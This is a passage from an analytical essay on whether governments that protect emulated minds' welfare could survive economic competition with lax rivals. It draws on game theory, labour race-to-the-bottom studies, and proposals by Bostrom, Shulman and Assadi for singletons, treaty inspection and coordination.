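Carlsmith listed suffering caused during the competition as another reason good values might be at a disadvantage. If the most competitive strategy involves exploiting people, someone who cares about those people has a reason to avoid it that her rival lacks.

The running example suggests how much life could go unprotected during the wait. Suppose a country starts with a million emulations, their number grows as fast as output, and the country leaves them unprotected for all 30 doublings. By the end it has about a quadrillion emulations, and 1.2 quadrillion years of life have been lived without protection, which is only about 13 months for each emulation in the final population. If the country then protects its emulations and they live for thousands of years, nearly all the life in its history will be protected. Someone who adds up happiness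 over all of history might accept the delay, but someone who thinks that deleting an unwilling emulation is murder would not.

The population grows so fast that half of those unprotected years fall within the last nine months, so the government could spare most of the emulations by introducing protections slightly early. If it did so two years before its rival ran out of room, and its growth then fell to 0.7, it would avoid about five sixths of the unprotected years and end up two thirds as large as its rival. If it had protected emulations from the beginning, it would have ended up a hundredth as large.

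A government that planned to start protecting emulated minds when growth ended would struggle to predict when that would be. If it switched ten years too early, its economy would end up about a seventh as large as its rival's. It could also find a reason to postpone protection every year, by waiting for expansion to other stars or for new technology that might allow a few more doublings.

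## Would protecting governments give up their rules first?

A protecting government might repeal its own rules because it expected to fall behind a lax rival, so the rival could win without buying its land or fighting a war. Bostrom and Shulman both raised this possibility. Repeal is more likely the more the government thinks it would lose by keeping the rules, and less likely the more it cares about emulations for their own sake.

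### A game between two governments

Suppose two countries of equal size both have emulations, and each government must decide whether to protect them or relax its rules. A government scores a fixed number of points for protecting its emulations. It also gains 1 point for every percentage point its country's share of their combined output is above half after ten years, and loses 2 for every percentage point below. Losses count for more because a country that falls behind might be overpowered. These scores are invented, like the growth rates in the running example.

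With a growth gap of 0.2, a country that protects emulated minds while its rival does not ends up with 12 percent of combined output, 38 percentage points less than half. It loses 76 points for this, and its rival gains 38. The table shows the results if each government values protection at 45 points, with the first country's score first.

| | Second country protects | Second country relaxes |
|---|---|---|
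| First country protects | 45, 45 | −31, 38 |
| First country relaxes | 38, −31 | 0, 0 |

Each government does best by copying the other. A government that relaxes while the other protects scores 38 instead of 45, and one that protects while the other relaxes scores −31 instead of 0. Both would prefer that both protect, but a government would have to be about 82 percent sure the other would protect before doing so itself. Two countries that both want protection could therefore both relax because each fears the other will.

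The outcome changes with the growth gap and with the value that both governments place on protection:

| Growth gap | Protection worth 10 points | Worth 45 points | Worth 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 (leisure, with other emulations covering the shifts) | Each copies the other | Both protect | Both protect |
| 0.20 (a tenth of output moved from investment to welfare) | Both relax | Each copies the other | Both protect |
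| 0.36 (the same, plus leisure that leaves machines idle) | Both relax | Both relax | Both protect |

In the cases where both governments relax their rules, each would do so even if it were certain that the other would protect, although both would score higher if neither relaxed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the governments would need an enforceable agreement to solve it, because reassurance would not be enough. A government that values protection at 100 points never relaxes its rules, because the most it can lose by protecting is half of combined output, which is worth 100 points.

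A rival that cares nothing for emulations will relax its rules whatever anyone else does. With a growth gap of 0.2, a government that values protection at 45 points would then score higher by repealing its own rules than by keeping them. But it could instead replace its welfare payments with leisure and have other emulations cover the shifts. It would then lose only 12 points by falling behind, rather than 76. Even if it valued this weaker protection at just 20 points, it would score 8, compared with 0 for full repeal.

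Short-sighted leaders might keep their rules for longer. Over three years, a growth gap of 0.2 lowers a country's share of combined output by about 15 percentage points, or 29 points in the game, so a government that valued protection at 45 points would keep its rules. If economies doubled every month, however, the country would lose nearly its whole share within three years.

Governments act on the growth gap they expect, which may be larger than the real one. For example, TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), a trade union policy brief, disputes the claim that strict job protection explains why Europe invests less in AI than the United States.

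### Have countries cut labour standards to compete?

Critics of globalisation have warned of a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken workers' rights to attract foreign companies. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) looked for this pattern in 148 developing countries between 1985 and 2002. They measured workers' rights to form unions, bargain and strike with an index that counts 37 kinds of violation. They tested whether a country's score moved with the average score of the others, weighted towards larger economies, after allowing for differences in income, trade and politics.

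When all other countries' scores fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere, or 2.4 points, lowered the average country's score by 3.8 percent. At this rate, countries would deepen each other's cuts but not drive standards straight to zero. If every country had its own reason to cut by one point, their reactions to each other would deepen the cut to about 1.7 points in the same year. Further effects could build up in later years, but Davies and Vadlamannati did not calculate the total.

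Enforcement weakened more than the law did. A similar fall in other countries' respect for workers' rights in practice lowered a country's own score for practice by 3 percent. The matching effect on laws was not statistically significant, although it was about 2 percent with countries weighted by income per person or openness to trade. Countries with weak standards reacted most strongly to each other. The published version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), reports the same pattern for 135 countries over 17 years.

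These results are less secure than they look. Standards that move together could be rising or falling, and Davies and Vadlamannati inferred a race to the bottom because the average was falling. The effect also changed sign when their 2011 draft allowed for worldwide trends by giving each year its own average instead of assuming a steady trend. They consider the reversal an artefact of comparing each country with an average that excludes it. They may be right, but the evidence still depends partly on a choice of method.

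*A Race to the Bottom?* (Olney 2010; journal version 2013) studied employment protection, such as the notice and compensation employers owe workers they dismiss. It covered 26 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and measured investment by the sales of American-owned companies there. Olney found that looser rules attracted more investment, especially the kinds that can move most easily, and that countries were undercutting each other's protections.

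*Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment* (Kamata 2020) extended the test of investment to 51 countries between 1985 and 2015. When a country's score for strictness fell by 1 percent, its stock of foreign investment was 1.2 percent higher the next year. The link seems to hold mainly for the 24 countries that were already OECD members in 1985. Several earlier studies that Kamata reviews found no link between investment and labour standards, or found that investors preferred countries with stronger rights.

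Competition for exports seems to have had no such effect. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, used data on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. They identified a country's competitors by how similar the competitors' exports were to its own and how much they sold. They looked only at cases where competitors' treatment of unions had got worse, because in a race to the bottom countries would respond to their competitors' cuts rather than their improvements. The effect on a country's own practices was close to zero in both datasets. They also found no sign that competition had stopped countries from improving their standards.

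Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not test competition for investment, so their results do not refute Olney's. An economy that grows by reinvestment is probably closer to Olney's case, because its size depends on where investors build. All these studies could also miss some of the fear that Bostrom described because, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi note, governments may react to changes they expect abroad before those changes happen.

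Evidence is also scarce on the protections that matter most to emulations. Janz and Messerschmidt point out that researchers lack comparable data on a wider range of labour rights, so most studies measure union rights. A country could keep union rights intact while allowing longer hours or lower pay, or the reverse.

Greater wealth may instead make governments more willing to keep or tighten their rules. In Im and McLaren's model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, countries that join the world economy choose stricter labour standards than they would in isolation, because they get richer and can afford them. As more countries join, standards may then fall or rise, depending on which countries compete with each other. A protecting country whose output multiplied a thousandfold might similarly value its emulations' welfare more highly. In a lax economy, the same wealth would go mainly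 to owners, who might not want to spend it on emulations' welfare.

If protecting governments did weaken their protections, the findings on enforcement suggest that the first sign might be fewer inspections. A government could keep its welfare standard in law but stop checking computers for hidden emulations. Other countries would find this harder to notice than a repeal, and those that suspected it might relax their own enforcement too.

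### Costly rules that countries keep

Countries do not always drop rules that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi observes that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. These countries could probably become more competitive by relaxing the restrictions, because they could use more energy without losing working hours and healthcare money to pollution. He accepts that the example is controversial, but thinks most readers could find another.

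Very different countries have also adopted similar limits on human cloning, even though no world authority can impose them. Assadi attributes such similarities to international institutions, networks of activists and informal discussion of policy. He cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a global elite that might gradually become a kind of world government.

Cloning is a weak test of whether countries can resist competition. A cloned baby would take as long to raise as any other, so countries give up very little by banning cloning. Restrictions on nuclear power are a better test, but few countries have fallen far behind because of them.

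Assadi gives two reasons why modern experience may understate competition. The first is that people today have much more than they need to survive, so they can put their values ahead of output. If growth ended while populations kept rising, incomes could fall back to subsistence and take away that freedom. In a lax economy, copying could push wages down to subsistence long before growth ended, but a protecting economy would keep its surplus as long as it kept its rules.

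The second reason is that technology has changed too quickly for competition to eliminate every practice that holds a country back. A rule that is a disadvantage with one technology may not matter with the next. If technological change slowed, competition would have more time to eliminate such practices.

Emulations could increase the growth gap by more than they speed up technological change, so faster change may not give costly rules more protection. If a rule today lowers a country's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year while the world economy grows by 3 percent, the country loses about 2 percent of its relative size by the time the world economy doubles. In the running example, the protecting economy loses 14 percent of its relative size each time the lax one doubles.

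### Bostrom's case for a singleton

If governments would give up their protections one at a time, they might have to stop competing with each other to keep them. Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a single authority over the whole world, could end that competition. Unlike a national government, a singleton has no outside rivals, so it can accept lower output without anyone overtaking it. In the game, neither country would have a reason to fear the other if one rule bound both.

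A singleton would also have to prevent any group inside it from becoming strong enough to overturn its constitution. Bostrom suggested that it might tax different kinds of mind at different rates and ban the creation of the most dangerous ones. It might also delay settling space widely until it could ensure that settlers and their descendants would obey its basic laws.

Otherwise, a singleton could be quite limited. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. Protecting emulations might require only a treaty that set one welfare standard for every country able to run them, as long as no country could break it or leave. Countries that protect emulations could meanwhile penalise trade with lax countries or take in emulations who left them, but this would not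 remove the advantage of lax rules.

Bostrom thought a singleton might become easier to create through surveillance and lie detection, diplomacy, or a series of disasters that showed the drawbacks of a divided world. He also warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. If such a government preferred lax rules, there would be no independent country left to protect emulations.

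### Inspectors who forget what they saw

A treaty between governments that distrust each other needs inspectors, but inspectors might be spies. Shulman proposed a solution that would be possible only with emulations. Each government would supply copies of an emulation it trusted to work in joint teams. The copies would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and every member could see what the others saw. The teams would test people throughout both countries for violations, and each member would have an independent way to alert the rest of the world.

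The governments would let inspectors send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for passing on military secrets in code. They would also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state to make them forget what they had seen. A country could then let inspectors in without helping a future attacker, unless it had broken the treaty. Shulman thought governments could gradually extend this system until it became a singleton.

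Returning an inspector to a saved state also erases the person she has since become. A protecting country could take part only if its laws allowed deletion with consent and some of its emulations agreed to it. Shulman had superorganisms in mind, whose members would readily accept being deleted.

The inspection software would be another weak point, because people might miss a trick in it even if the code were published. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote nuclear inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead. A country could use it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

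Shulman expected coordination to become infeasible once emulations had spread through space. He thought people should choose and train the first emulations carefully, because competition might change emulations' values before they managed to cooperate.

### Assadi's three safeguards

Assadi considers a singleton too narrow a requirement, at least if it means a world government. He lists three things that could each, in principle, stop competition from determining the future:

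1. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage.
2. Strong multilateral coordination could let independent countries restrain themselves together.
3. A strong defensive advantage could let each country ignore its competitors.

His first example of coordination comes from Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places, moved over one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. A hidden computer running emulations would be harder to detect than a boat in the wrong place, so a treaty on emulations would depend more on inspectors.

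Governments could also put up money as a guarantee. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. Fast growth would quickly weaken a fixed deposit. If the lax economy in the running example deposited a tenth of its yearly output, that deposit would equal only about 0.1 percent of its yearly output five years later. The deposit would have to grow with the economy, perhaps by being held as shares in its companies.

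Agreement would be easier if people's values became more alike. Assadi notes that some apparent disagreements about values may be about facts. If some governments relaxed their rules because they doubted that emulations could suffer, convincing evidence of suffering might change their minds. That evidence would make no difference to a government that already believed emulations suffer and put growth first.

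Assadi calls a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future". He calculates a lower bound on its probability by multiplying three numbers:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The true probability could be higher, because a safeguard might exist and still fail. For example, a world government might break up or never use its power to protect anyone. These figures leave out human extinction, which would prevent either outcome.

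The three probabilities are linked. Countries that failed to form a world government because they distrusted each other would probably struggle to coordinate in other ways too. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate, but he argues that dismissing the danger requires being very confident in at least some of the safeguards. With equal confidence in all three, each safeguard would need a probability of almost 80 percent at its step for the bound to fall below 1 percent.

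The calculation also assumes that competition always wins when all three safeguards are absent. This is doubtful if protection slows growth only a little or if growth ends early. With a growth gap of 0.024, a protecting country that starts equal to its rival still has 44 percent of their combined output after ten years, so its government would have little reason to give up its rules. If competition won in only half of the cases without safeguards, the bound would fall from 0.21 to about 0.1.
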